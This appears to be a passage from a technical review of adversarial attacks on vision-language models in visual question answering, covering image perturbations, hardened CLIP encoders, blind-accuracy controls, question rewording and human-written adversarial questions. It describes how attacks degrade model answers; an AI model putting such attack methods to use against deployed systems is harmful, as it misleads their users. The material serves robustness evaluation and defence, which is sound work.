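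Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with its original CLIP encoder and with four hardened versions, using their sequence of attacks on several human answers. Two of the hardened encoders are versions of TeCoA, which retrains CLIP on labelled photographs so that altered ones still get the right label. The other two are versions of FARE, which needs no labels. For each photograph x, FARE's training tries to make

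max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

as small as possible. Here φ is the encoder in training, φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, and the maximum runs over every altered photograph z within the perturbation budget. The hardened encoder thus learns to give an altered photograph nearly the same description in numbers that the original encoder gives the unaltered one.

These are the results on v2. The attacked scores come from 500 sampled images and the clean scores from all available ones.

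| Encoder | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

With the original encoder, LLaVA scores far below what it would get by always answering "yes", so the attack evidently overrides the language prior as well as the picture. At 4/255, the encoders trained at the smaller budget are also slightly below that score, and the other two are six to eight points above it.

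With the best encoders, LLaVA keeps about 30% accuracy under attack, and in principle all of it could come from the question alone. If its blind accuracy is in the forties, like that of older question-only models, it could answer more questions correctly without the image than it does under attack. FARE's ratio at 4/255 would be 0.13 if blind accuracy were 25%, −0.14 if it were 35% and −0.62 if it were 45%.

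The missing measurement is LLaVA's accuracy on the same 500 samples without the images. It would take little compute, because Schlarmann and colleagues left LLaVA's language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder unchanged. Without an image, all five versions are therefore the same model, and one run would be enough. With a blank image, each encoder would need its own run.

An evaluator still couldn't tell from the blind accuracy alone how many of the remaining correct answers are guesses. With a blind accuracy of 43% and an attacked accuracy of 30.5%, all of the questions LLaVA gets right under attack could be ones it also gets right blind, or none of them could be. The evaluator needs both results for each question.

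Other tasks give indirect evidence of how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the language prior. A caption prompt contains no information about what is in the picture, and the writing in an image is hard to guess from a question, so the prior helps much less on captions and TextVQA than on VQA v2. The next table compares FARE with an undefended model from Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models with Architecture and Prompt Design*. Their model also joins CLIP to the Vicuna language model, and the attack is simpler, using 100 iterations of APGD. Caption results are CIDEr scores, and the brackets show the share of the original score that remains after the attack.

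| Model and budget | v2 | TextVQA | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, trained and attacked at 4/255 | 68.3 to 30.5 (45%) | 27.6 to 10.9 (39%) | 102.4 to 40.9 (40%) |
| Original CLIP, attacked at 8/255 | 73.89 to 27.56 (37%) | 37.10 to 4.80 (13%) | 116.35 to 6.32 (5%) |

Both models score roughly 30% on v2 after the attack, but the undefended model's captions have become almost worthless, which suggests that much of its v2 score comes from guessing. With FARE, LLaVA keeps about the same share of its score on all three tasks, so it must still be getting a fair amount of information from the altered images. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern as Bhagwatkar and colleagues when they attacked an undefended LLaVA at 8/255 using one reference answer. The model still scored 26.34% on v2, but its caption score fell from 100.34 to 5.06.

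Schlarmann and colleagues also measured how far encoder outputs were from the original encoder's output for the unaltered photographs, using 500 ImageNet photographs and attacks at 4/255. The attack moved the original encoder's output by an average squared distance of 903.8. For FARE trained at 4/255, the distance was 47.6 before the attack and 81.9 after it. For TeCoA trained at 4/255, it was 292.7 before and 335.0 after. LLaVA's accuracy on v2 is about the same with FARE or TeCoA, so this distance is a poor guide to how many questions a model can still answer.

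### Yes/no questions near and below chance

In Zhang and colleagues' VizWiz results, the attack with the real question reduced InstructBLIP's accuracy from 81.74% to 63.71% on yes/no questions and from 39.14% to 8.44% on "other" questions. The model kept 78% of its original accuracy on yes/no questions but only 22% on "other" questions, which makes yes/no questions look much more robust.

How much of the 63.71% reflects the image depends almost entirely on InstructBLIP's accuracy without the image, which they didn't measure. If that blind accuracy is 50% on these yes/no questions, the ratio is 0.43. At 60% it is 0.17, and at 65% it is slightly negative. Always answering "yes" scores 61.20% on the yes/no questions in v2, so the higher values are quite plausible, although VizWiz may have a different balance of answers.

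"Other" questions are harder to guess than yes/no questions, and InstructBLIP's 8.44% under attack could be above or below what it would score without the images. The same loss of visual information could therefore leave a low score on "other" questions and a high one on yes/no questions.

Yes/no accuracy can also fall far below chance. Random "yes" and "no" replies would score at least 50% when every annotator answered "yes" or "no". Zhang and colleagues used the CW method to attack a version of InstructBLIP built on the language model FlanT5-XL. CW penalises the total change to the image instead of limiting the change to each colour value. Yes/no accuracy on v2 fell from 91.31% to 16.87% when the attack used the real questions, and to 18.41% when it used ten random ones.

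An attack made without access to the question can't be designed to produce whichever of "yes" or "no" is wrong. It seems more likely that many of the replies were neither "yes" nor "no", although the attack might also have reversed what the model detected in the image. Counting those replies would show whether this happened. The same attack on the Vicuna version of InstructBLIP left yes/no accuracy at about 73%, so the result depends heavily on the language model.

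### Which kinds of question survive

In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) attacked only the image encoder. For v2, they altered each image so that the encoder would no longer match it with a short description of the main object, such as "a photo of a sheep". The attack used neither the question nor its answers. They tested a normal budget of 8/255 and a strong one of 51/255, which makes the changes easy to see. These are the results with APGD.

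| Model | Clean | ε = 8/255 | ε = 51/255 | Encoder recognises the main object at 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.43 | 67.41 | 44.60 | 0.15% |
| BLIP-2 | 66.94 | 52.51 | 40.69 | 0.01% |
| InstructBLIP | 76.07 | 58.83 | 39.60 | 0.01% |

The three models' accuracies are more than 11 points apart before the strong attack but within five points of each other after it, close to the question-only model's accuracy of 44.26%. This is roughly what we would expect if the attack destroyed the visual information and left the language prior.

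However, the encoder's failure to recognise the main object isn't enough to establish that. With the strong CW attack, LLaVA's encoder recognised the main object in only 0.04% of the images, but LLaVA still scored 75.16% on v2. The altered images must have kept most of the information LLaVA needed.

LLaVA's accuracy fell most on questions beginning with "what", such as those about rooms, animals and colours, and least on those beginning with words like "is", "has" and "can". The supplementary material to *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* reports a similar pattern for the other two models. Cui and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may guess some answers from the question, as when it says that a cow is lying down because it is "resting". They give more weight to a second explanation, that the questions it still answers correctly may concern parts of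 the scene that the attack did not affect, such as the time of day.

But questions beginning with "is", "has" or "can" are mostly yes/no questions, and a blind model does well on those. In the InstructBLIP example, losing the image completely would lower accuracy by about 27 points on yes/no questions and 40 on "other" questions. Accuracy on yes/no questions would therefore fall less even if the attack damaged every part of the picture equally. Blind scores for each question type would help distinguish between the two explanations.

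Guessing seems the better explanation for one case in the sample answers. After a strong attack on a photograph of two giraffes, LLaVA described the picture as a painting of a man and a dog pulling a cart. It then answered "no" to all five yes/no questions about the photograph, and all five answers counted as correct. It also answered "no" when asked why there was an open pavilion. Before the attack, LLaVA had answered "yes" to one of the five questions, "Is the giraffe a baby?", and that answer had also counted as correct.

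Prompt text that gives away the answer can completely hide the damage from an image attack. In a separate test, Cui and colleagues asked models to name the main object in each image. The strong APGD attack reduced BLIP-2's accuracy from 86.47% to 2.37%. When they added a sentence describing the correct object to the prompt, BLIP-2 scored 97.67% before the attack and 98.43% after it. They suspect that BLIP-2 ignored the image and repeated the description. With the same kind of description, LLaVA's accuracy still fell from 93.74% to 37.65%, so it apparently kept using the attacked image.

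### Different language models with the same encoder

If guessing accounts for part of the remaining accuracy, changing the language model should change that accuracy even when the image encoder stays the same. Bhagwatkar and colleagues paired five language models of about the same size with the same CLIP encoder and compared them under an APGD attack at 8/255.

| Language model | v2, clean | v2, attacked | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, attacked |
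|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 70.00 | 26.73 | 119.02 | 12.54 |
| Llama 2 | 76.73 | 40.73 | 6.95 | 1.13 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 76.05 | 38.60 | 68.31 | 19.15 |
| Mistral Instruct | 76.64 | 41.86 | 94.55 | 23.48 |
| Mistral | 76.47 | 42.61 | 109.23 | 28.42 |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that Mistral is the most robust and Vicuna the least. The gap of almost 16 points between them on v2 could also mean that Mistral is better at guessing v2 answers, or that it falls back on a sensible guess where Vicuna produces something else. But Mistral's captions under attack are also better than Vicuna's, which guessing explains less easily. Llama 2's captions score badly even without an attack because they are too long, so they can't help explain its result on v2. A blind score for each of the five models would show how much of the v2 gap exists without any image.

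### Comparing LLaVA-1.5 with Llama 3.2 Vision

Fox and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 87.4% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 42.8% for Llama 3.2 Vision. Under attack, LLaVA's accuracy fell by up to 36.0 points and Llama's by up to 10.4. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama was more robust, particularly at large budgets.

The two largest drops come from very different attacks. Llama's occurred at 4/255, where LLaVA lost only 6.8 points, while LLaVA's occurred at 255/255, which does not limit the changes. The relative drop in the table is the share of clean accuracy that the model lost.

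| ε | LLaVA attacked | LLaVA drop | LLaVA relative drop | Llama attacked | Llama drop | Llama relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 7.0 | 8% | 36.2 | 6.6 | 15% |
| 4/255 | 80.6 | 6.8 | 8% | 32.4 | 10.4 | 24% |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 8.4 | 10% | 33.0 | 9.8 | 23% |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 10.6 | 12% | 36.2 | 6.6 | 15% |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 20.0 | 23% | 37.4 | 5.4 | 13% |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 36.0 | 41% | 31.4 | 10.2 | 25% |

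The last Llama drop is measured from 41.6%, because Fox and colleagues had to restart that run with a new sample.

Llama loses more percentage points of accuracy than LLaVA at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and LLaVA loses more at the other budgets. As a share of its original accuracy, Llama loses more at every budget up to 16/255, the range in which a person might not notice the changes to the image. LLaVA's remaining accuracy is higher at every budget. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the measure and the budget. With 500 questions, some of the differences are also within the margin of error.

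Fox and colleagues argue that measuring the drop in accuracy reduces the problem of Llama's low starting point. But a low starting point also limits how far accuracy can drop. To lose 36.0 points, Llama would have had to fall to 6.8%, far below what a model can score on v2 by guessing alone.

Llama's clean accuracy is slightly lower than the question-only model's 44.26%, even though this test uses a more generous matching rule. Meta reports 75.2% for Llama on v2, and Fox and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from their own prompt format, image processing or generation settings. Llama may have barely used the images in this test even before the attack.

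Neither model has a published blind score under this scoring rule, so the ratio can only be calculated from assumed values. At 4/255, LLaVA's ratio is 0.86 if its blind accuracy is 40% and 0.82 if it is 50%. Llama's is 0.19 if its blind accuracy is 30% and −2.7 if it is 40%. LLaVA has the higher ratio in every case, the reverse of the paper's ranking, but Llama's ratio depends so heavily on the assumed blind accuracy that we can learn very little from it. No measure can rank the two models until Llama is tested with a working set-up.

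LLaVA's 51.4% accuracy at 255/255 could well be close to its blind accuracy. This setting puts no limit on the changes, so a perfect search could turn the photograph into a picture of something else and get a wrong answer almost every time. The attack in this test seems to have done little more than make the photographs unrecognisable.

### Defences tested in 2026

Malik and colleagues tested three hardened encoders with their stronger attack sequence at 8/255. Only AdvXL-H clearly beats the score for always answering "yes" on VQA v2, and even its 30.32% could be lower than LLaVA's accuracy without the image.

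Wang and colleagues trained another hardened encoder, DAFT, and compared it with TeCoA and FARE in LLaVA at the same budget. Its average accuracy over several VQA datasets was 0.6 points higher than TeCoA's and 1.4 points higher than FARE's. Its average caption score was 8.0 points higher than TeCoA's and 1.8 points higher than FARE's. The two scales aren't comparable, but if LLaVA guesses the answers to many of the same questions with all three encoders, VQA accuracy will show only part of the difference between them.

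R-Adapt, the defence in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), adjusts how the image encoder distributes its attention. It raised Qwen3-VL's VQA accuracy under attack from 37.9% to between 71.3% and 72.4%. Clean accuracy with the defence was 98.3% to 99.3%, much higher than models normally score on v2, so the sample probably contained only questions that the undefended model had answered correctly. Filtering questions this way also raises blind accuracy, the model's score without images. If a model scores 75% with images and 45% without, and still answers correctly, with the image, every question it can answer without it, its blind accuracy on the filtered questions is 45/75, or 60%. On such a sample, the undefended model's 37.9% under attack would be well below blind accuracy, and the defended model's 72% would be only moderately above it.

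PDA, the defence by Xu and colleagues, rewords and splits the question and then takes a vote. It raises a different problem because it works entirely on the text. Voting over several versions of a question might also improve the model's guesses, and splitting the question could reveal part of the answer. Xu and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the program that splits the question not to add outside knowledge. Running PDA with blank images would show whether it raises blind accuracy. If it doesn't, the higher score under attack must come from better use of the image.

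Their threat model also assumes that the attacker alters the image only for the original question, before PDA rewords that question. An attacker who knew about the defence could prepare the image for many questions at once. Zhang and colleagues' attack with random questions shows that such images can mislead a model on questions the attacker has never seen. PDA's accuracy of 75.4% under attack may therefore overstate its protection against an attacker who expects it.

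A model that resists small pixel changes may still do badly on natural variations in images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on such variations, in tasks that included VQA, and found that hardened CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. This may be partly because hardening lowers accuracy even on unaltered images, by 3 to 11 points on VQA v2 in Schlarmann and colleagues' results.

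### Controls for an attack test

Schlarmann, Zhang, Cui, Fox and their colleagues do not report blind scores, which would make the accuracy that remains after their attacks easier to interpret. An evaluator can add these scores and a random-noise test by running the attacked model a few more times with the same questions, prompt and scoring program.

| Control | What the model receives | What the comparison shows |
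|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The original image with random changes as large as the attack's | How much of the drop any disturbance of that size would cause |
| Blank image | The question with a uniform image | What the model can answer without visual information |
| Mismatched image | The question with an unaltered photograph from another question | What the model can answer when a normal photograph is irrelevant or misleading |

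The noise used as a control should be as large as the attack's changes, but uniform noise with the same limit ε may be smaller. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε has a root-mean-square size of ε/√3, or about 0.58ε. Gradient attacks often push many colour values to the limit, so their changes can be larger overall. Adding either +ε or −ε at random to each value gives noise at least as large as any attack within the budget, except for values already close to 0 or 255.

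At 4/255 or 8/255, such noise will probably reduce an ordinary model's accuracy only slightly, so nearly all of the drop will be due to the attacker's search. At 128/255, noise alone could make a photograph hard to recognise. Without this control, the 20-point drop that Fox and colleagues measured for LLaVA at that budget isn't evidence that the search achieved anything.

If a blank image and a mismatched photograph give different scores, calculating the ratio with both is better than choosing one. The mismatched photograph is the fairer comparison for an attack that replaces one apparent object with another, because the model may describe what that photograph shows.

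Another check is to swap the attacked images between questions, so that each question comes with an attacked image made from a different photograph. If accuracy stays the same, the attacked images no longer contain anything useful for answering their own questions. If accuracy rises, the attack was misleading the model about the question it was built for.

The evaluator should also run each control as many times as the attack. If the evaluator attacks each question eight times and keeps the lowest score, the noise control needs eight different noise samples and the mismatched control needs eight different photographs, again with the lowest score kept for each question. Otherwise, some of the difference between the attack and the controls will come only from the number of tries.

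## Testing changes to the question

An attacker can also edit the question instead of the image. A perturbation budget keeps changes to an image too small to affect the right answer, but changes to words can't be made that small. Replacing one word in a six-word question may preserve its meaning or turn it into a different question.

A model can therefore fail in two opposite ways. It may change its answer when only the question's wording has changed, which researchers call oversensitivity, or keep its answer when the meaning has changed, which *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) calls overstability. Suppose a photograph shows a man on a couch beside a table, and the model answers "couch" to "What is the man sitting on?"

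| Edited question | Model still answers "couch" | Model now answers "table" |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the man seated on?" | Correct | Oversensitive |
| "What is the man sitting next to?" | Overstable | Correct |

An attack that only swaps in synonyms tests the first row. A model that answered "couch" to everything would pass that test perfectly.

### Answers that depend on the first few words

A language prior that depends mainly on how the question begins can make a model overstable. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested three models on v1 questions cut off partway through. After half the question, the models had already settled on their final answer in 40% to 49% of cases, and their accuracy was 67% to 74% of their accuracy on the full question. On yes/no questions, one model was as accurate after the first few words as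 with the full question.

When the question was "How many different directions are the benches facing?", one model answered "2" after receiving only "How many", and the remaining words didn't change its answer. Because it relied on the opening words, it would probably answer "2" to any paraphrase that begins with "How many", and so appear robust, but a paraphrase with the same meaning and a different opening could change its answer.

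An early answer can be reasonable, though. For "What type of surface is the man standing on?", the model's answer was "grass" from "What type of surface" onward, and those four words are enough for a sensible guess from the photograph.

### Deleting, replacing and adding words

Mudrakarta and colleagues found both failures in the classifier from *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer*, which chooses from 3,000 answers and scores 61.1% on the v1 validation questions. They first measured how much each word contributed to the model's answer, using a method called integrated gradients. Let x be the question in numerical form, x′ an empty question, and F the probability of the model's answer. The contribution of word i is

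(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α rises from 0 to 1, the empty question gradually turns into the real one while the image stays the same. The integral adds up the word's effect on the answer's probability along the way. The contributions of all the words sum to the answer's probability with the full question minus its probability with the empty one.

General words such as "what", "how" and "there" often contributed most, while nouns often contributed very little. Three tests followed from this.

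Mudrakarta and colleagues first deleted every word except the most influential ones. When they left only the word "color", which emptied most questions, the model kept more than half of its accuracy. With no words, it kept 44.3% of its accuracy, scoring about 27%. They conclude that the model relies largely on the image. But always answering "yes" also scores about 27% on these questions, so the model may have just given common answers when it had no question.

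In the second test, they replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "childhood", "copyrights" or "tweet". Averaged over ten nouns, the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. In a separate example, the model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and gave the same answer when asked how fast the bricks were speaking.

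The 75.6% is good evidence of overstability, but it isn't an error rate. "What color is the childhood?" has no right answer, and a classifier can only output an answer from its list. On some yes/no questions, the old answer may be right for the new noun.

In the third test, they put a phrase with no bearing on the answer in front of each question.

| Added phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
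| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| Worst of these three | 19% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| Worst of these three | 46.9% |

The first three phrases, built from words that had contributed strongly to the model's answers, did far more damage than the other three. The word "many" may lead the model to answer with a number. In an example from *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) that fits this explanation, adding "many" changed a model's answer from "yellow" to "1".

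Trying several phrases also makes an attack look stronger. Even the three mild phrases lowered accuracy by 14 points when one failure was enough to count the question as wrong, compared with 5 to 11 points for each phrase alone.

### Paraphrases written by people

Rephrasing a question is a more realistic change than adding "in not many words" to the start, because people do phrase the same question in different ways. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) built the VQA-Rephrasings dataset to test this in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*. They took one question for each of the 40,504 validation images in v2 and had people rephrase it three times. The writers saw the question and its correct answer, and each rephrasing had to have the same answer. Other people then checked the grammar and whether the rephrasing kept the original meaning. They rejected 1,320 of the 121,512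 rephrasings, which were sent back for rewriting.

Each group has four versions of a question, including the original. The consensus score CS(k) is the share of all possible sets of k versions in which the model answers every version correctly. If it answers c of the four correctly, the score for that group is

CS(k) = C(c, k) / C(4, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. A model that gets three versions right scores 0.75 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2, 0.25 for k = 3 and 0 for k = 4. An answer counts as correct if its VQA accuracy is above zero, so a match with one of the ten people is enough. A switch from "couch" to "chair" would therefore not lower the score in the earlier couch example.

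Shah and colleagues tested four models. They also trained three of them with a new method, in which a model learns to rephrase a question using the image and its own answer, and then to answer the rephrased question.

| Model | Accuracy on rephrasings | All four versions correct | Accuracy after new training | All four correct after new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAN | 46.87 | 32.76 | not tested | not tested |
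| BUTD | 51.22 | 34.47 | 52.58 | 42.55 |
| Pythia | 54.20 | 39.49 | 55.65 | 44.30 |
| BAN | 55.87 | 39.87 | 56.59 | 48.18 |

MUTAN scored 59.08% on the original questions, 12 points more than on the rephrasings. The share of groups in which it got all four versions right is much lower, but ordinary errors reduce that share as well as inconsistency. MUTAN earned some credit on 56.68% of all versions, so it could have got all four right in at most 56.68% of the groups. About 58% of the answers that earned credit came from groups in which it got every version right.

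The original answer lists may account for part of the 12-point drop. The writers had to keep one listed answer correct, but not the others. If a writer rephrased "Where is the dog?" as "What is the dog lying on?", "on floor" would still fit but "near food bowl" wouldn't.

The new training raised BAN's score for all four versions by 8.3 points but raised its accuracy on the rephrasings by only 0.7 points. The model became more consistent without getting many more answers right. VQA-Rephrasings never requires a model to change its answer, so Shah and colleagues' results don't rule out that the training made the models more overstable.

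### Automatic attacks on the wording

In *VQAttack*, Yin and colleagues compared their method with two older attacks that change only the question. BERT-Attack replaces words with alternatives suggested by a language model, and Rewrite-Rollback generates a new version of the sentence. The table shows v2 success rates averaged over all 20 combinations of source and target model, and also includes the three attacks that change only the image.

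| Attack | What it changes | Average success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite-Rollback | Question | 3.5% | 1.62% to 6.30% |
| BERT-Attack | Question | 7.9% | 5.02% to 12.20% |
| FDA | Image | 8.5% | 3.52% to 14.52% |
| DR | Image | 9.9% | 4.36% to 24.84% |
| SSP | Image | 19.9% | 7.94% to 38.26% |

The best image attack, SSP, was far more successful than either text attack, but BERT-Attack did almost as well as the other two image attacks. On TextVQA, BERT-Attack also came close to SSP, averaging 9.6% to SSP's 13.0%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that questions are generally harder to attack than images.

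The text attacks could also change little of each question. Yin and colleagues required the new question to have a similarity of at least 0.95 to the original, on a scale where 1 means that a sentence encoder treats the two as the same. Questions in v2 average 6.21 words, and only some of those words carry much information. Replacing even one of the informative words may push the similarity below 0.95.

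Transfer between models does not seem to fully explain the text attacks' low success rates. These attacks tried out their changes on one VQA model before Yin and colleagues gave the changed questions to another. When the target was the source model's own VQA version, the text attacks could apparently query the target itself, but BERT-Attack still succeeded on only 8.24% to 15.16% of the v2 questions. SSP's success rate rose to between 41.94% and 61.36% in the same tests.

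Using questions that all five models answer correctly may have lowered the rates further, since many of these questions may be easy to answer from the language prior.

Low success rates on these tests don't show that a model understands the question, because an overstable model would also resist synonyms very well. The rates also don't measure resistance to other kinds of edits. BERT-Attack only replaces words, so it would never try adding "in not many words", which nearly halved the accuracy of the older classifier. Some successful attacks may not be failures of the model, because the new word may have changed the right answer.

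### When the original answers no longer fit

The answer list comes from ten people who saw the original question, so it can be wrong for an edited one. If an edit turns "What is the man sitting on?" into "What is the man sitting next to?", a model that correctly answers "table" scores 0 against the old list, and the attack counts as successful. A model that wrongly keeps answering "couch" gets full credit.

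In *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues tried three automatic text attacks on the questions for 5,000 images, and many of the edited questions no longer had the same answer as the original. Sears translates a question into another language and back, Textfooler replaces words with synonyms, and Sememe+PSO replaces words with others that share basic units of meaning. Some replacements, such as "skylights" for "window", were generally close in meaning but didn't fit the particular image.

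| Attack | Success rate | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textfooler | 1.4% | 69.1 | 67.8 | 39.5 |
| Sears | 11.6% | 69.1 | 63.0 | 3.0 |
| Sememe+PSO | 88.6% | 84.9 | 12.5 | 35.9 |

Sememe+PSO has a high success rate, but it attacks only questions longer than ten words, which were 5.2% of the total. Over all the questions, its success rate is about 4.6%. Longer questions have more words to replace, and also more chances to change the meaning by accident.

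Changing one word can reverse a question's answer while leaving most of the sentence the same, so a similarity limit doesn't ensure that the old answers still fit. The safest remedy is to collect ten new answers for each edited question. It takes less work to have people check whether the old answers still fit, as Shah and colleagues did in part.

Evaluators can sometimes test for overstability without collecting new answers, because the v2 validation set has about five questions per image, each with its own ten-answer list. They can look for two questions about the same photograph that begin alike but have different answers, such as "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" A model that gives the same answer to both is probably relying too little on the rest of the question.

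### Questions written to fool a model

Two datasets from 2021, AdVQA and Adversarial VQA, avoid the problem of outdated answers by collecting entirely new questions. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdVQA, and Li and colleagues introduced Adversarial VQA. For both, people wrote a question about an image, saw the model's answer at once, and tried again if the model was right.

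| | AdVQA | Adversarial VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Images | COCO photographs | Web images, social media posts and film stills |
| Model to fool | MoViE+MCAN, winner of the 2020 VQA competition | LXMERT or one of two sizes of UNITER, chosen at random |
| Average tries | 5.25 | 1.6 |
| Model's error rate after checks | 37.69% | 38.1% |
| Test questions | 23,399 | About 26,400 |
| Share of yes/no questions | 17.89% | 11.40% |

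For AdVQA, two other people checked that the model's answer was wrong and that the question was valid, meaning the image was necessary and sufficient to answer it. A third person settled disagreements. About 14% of the claimed successes failed this check. Ten people then answered each remaining question and could write "unanswerable". Sheng and colleagues also mixed in questions with known answers to identify careless workers.

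Li and colleagues collected their questions in three rounds and retrained the models on the new questions after each of the first two. The writer of each successful question gave the correct answer, and nine other people then answered it and rated their confidence. Li and colleagues dropped questions on which nobody agreed, and stopped counting a question as a success if more than three of the nine gave the model's answer. If exactly three gave it, the question could still count, although the model's supposedly wrong answer would score 0.9.

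The next table shows how models trained on the ordinary benchmark did on the test questions. UNITER-B is the smaller UNITER model. The question-only model is BERT for AdVQA and UNITER-B without image information for Adversarial VQA.

| | AdVQA | Adversarial VQA | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.18 | 78.15 | About 81 |
| UNITER-B | 25.16 | 18.81 | About 72 |
| Question only | 26.9 | About 19 | 39 to 46 |

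UNITER-B did no better with images than the question-only models did without them, but it may still have used the images. Every test question is one that a strong model got wrong while using the image, and similar models are likely to make the same mistake. If the first model wrongly detected a hat and answered "yes", a second model that also detects a hat will do worse than one that guesses. On AdVQA's yes/no questions, BERT scored 67.58% without images, while VisualBERT, a related model that uses them, scored 55.51%.

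Because of this selection, the low scores are weak evidence of how often a model would fail on ordinary questions. MoViE+MCAN scored 10.33% on AdVQA, but a second copy, trained from a different random starting point, scored 26.64%. Some questions evidently exploited quirks of the first copy. Sheng and colleagues note that the second copy may also have scored higher because they used AdVQA's validation questions to choose its best version.

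MoViE+MCAN scored 10.33% on questions that it had supposedly all got wrong, because some of its answers matched one of the ten on the question's list, even though at least two people had judged each of them wrong. On a subset where all ten people gave the same answer, it scored only about 0.1%, so nearly all of its credit came from lists with several different answers.

AdVQA has a smaller share of yes/no questions than VQA v2, but this accounts for only a little of the drop in accuracy. VisualBERT scored 28.70% on AdVQA. It would score about 34% if AdVQA had v2's mix of answer types and the model's accuracy on each type stayed the same.

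Most of these questions were hard because of what they asked, and their wording probably mattered less. Number questions make up 41.91% of AdVQA's test set, compared with 12.31% of v2. Li and colleagues examined 900 of their questions and found that 29.6% required counting and 15.4% required reading text in the image. They also tested UNITER-B on VQA-Rephrasings, which contains paraphrases of ordinary questions. It scored 64.56%, well above the older models, but failed on four out of five of the new questions.

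### Agreement on the harder questions

Models' low scores on the questions that fool them don't seem to be even partly due to people finding those questions confusing, which could produce answer lists on which full credit is hard to get. When people are scored against each other's answers, they get about 10 points more on AdVQA than on VQA v2, and about 3 points less on Adversarial VQA.

The lower figure is partly due to both new datasets having few yes/no questions, which people agree on most. If people agreed as much on each answer type as they do on v2, they would score about 78% on AdVQA and 75% on Adversarial VQA. Their measured scores are higher, at 91.18% and 78.15%.

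Sheng and colleagues think their questions may be more specific, since the writer had to decide whether the model was clearly wrong. The checks must also have raised agreement, because they removed many unclear questions. The option to write "unanswerable" probably raised it too, because people who would otherwise have made different guesses could give the same answer. "Unanswerable" was the most common answer to AdVQA's "other" questions, and the models' answer vocabulary didn't include it.

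Whether annotators agree more on AdVQA than on v2 depends on the measure. At least three people gave the same answer to 97.7% of AdVQA's validation questions, compared with 93.4% in v2. But all ten agreed on only 27.2% of AdVQA's validation questions, while Jolly and colleagues found complete agreement on 33% of v2's.

### Consistency in current models

The scores on AdVQA and Adversarial VQA come from models from 2021 or earlier, and current models are far stronger. Counting, which people often used to fool the older models, is still difficult. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. On 61.8% of the counting questions, all eight models failed in all three runs, compared with 16.0% of questions overall. These figures don't include GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the results later.

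Current models do much better on questions that people find easy, but not always consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, some with images and some with only text, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and related versions, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

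Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the versions in these families can differ in wording, objects or layout. They are therefore not pure paraphrases, and a model that fails on one may have misread the question, miscounted different objects or made a random error.

Random errors alone could explain most of the drop. If the stricter score requires four correct answers and each has an independent 97% chance of being right, all four would be right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. That is close to the measured average, so the models may not be especially sensitive to the changes between versions.

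On VQA-Rephrasings, 56.68% of MUTAN's answers earned credit. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered all four versions of a question correctly in only about 10% of the groups, but it did so in 32.76%. Its errors were concentrated on questions that it tended to get wrong in any wording.

An evaluator can separate the effect of wording from random variation by asking the original question as many times as there are paraphrases, with the same settings. If a model answers all four repeats of the original correctly 88% of the time and all four paraphrases correctly 86% of the time, the wording accounts for only about two percentage points.
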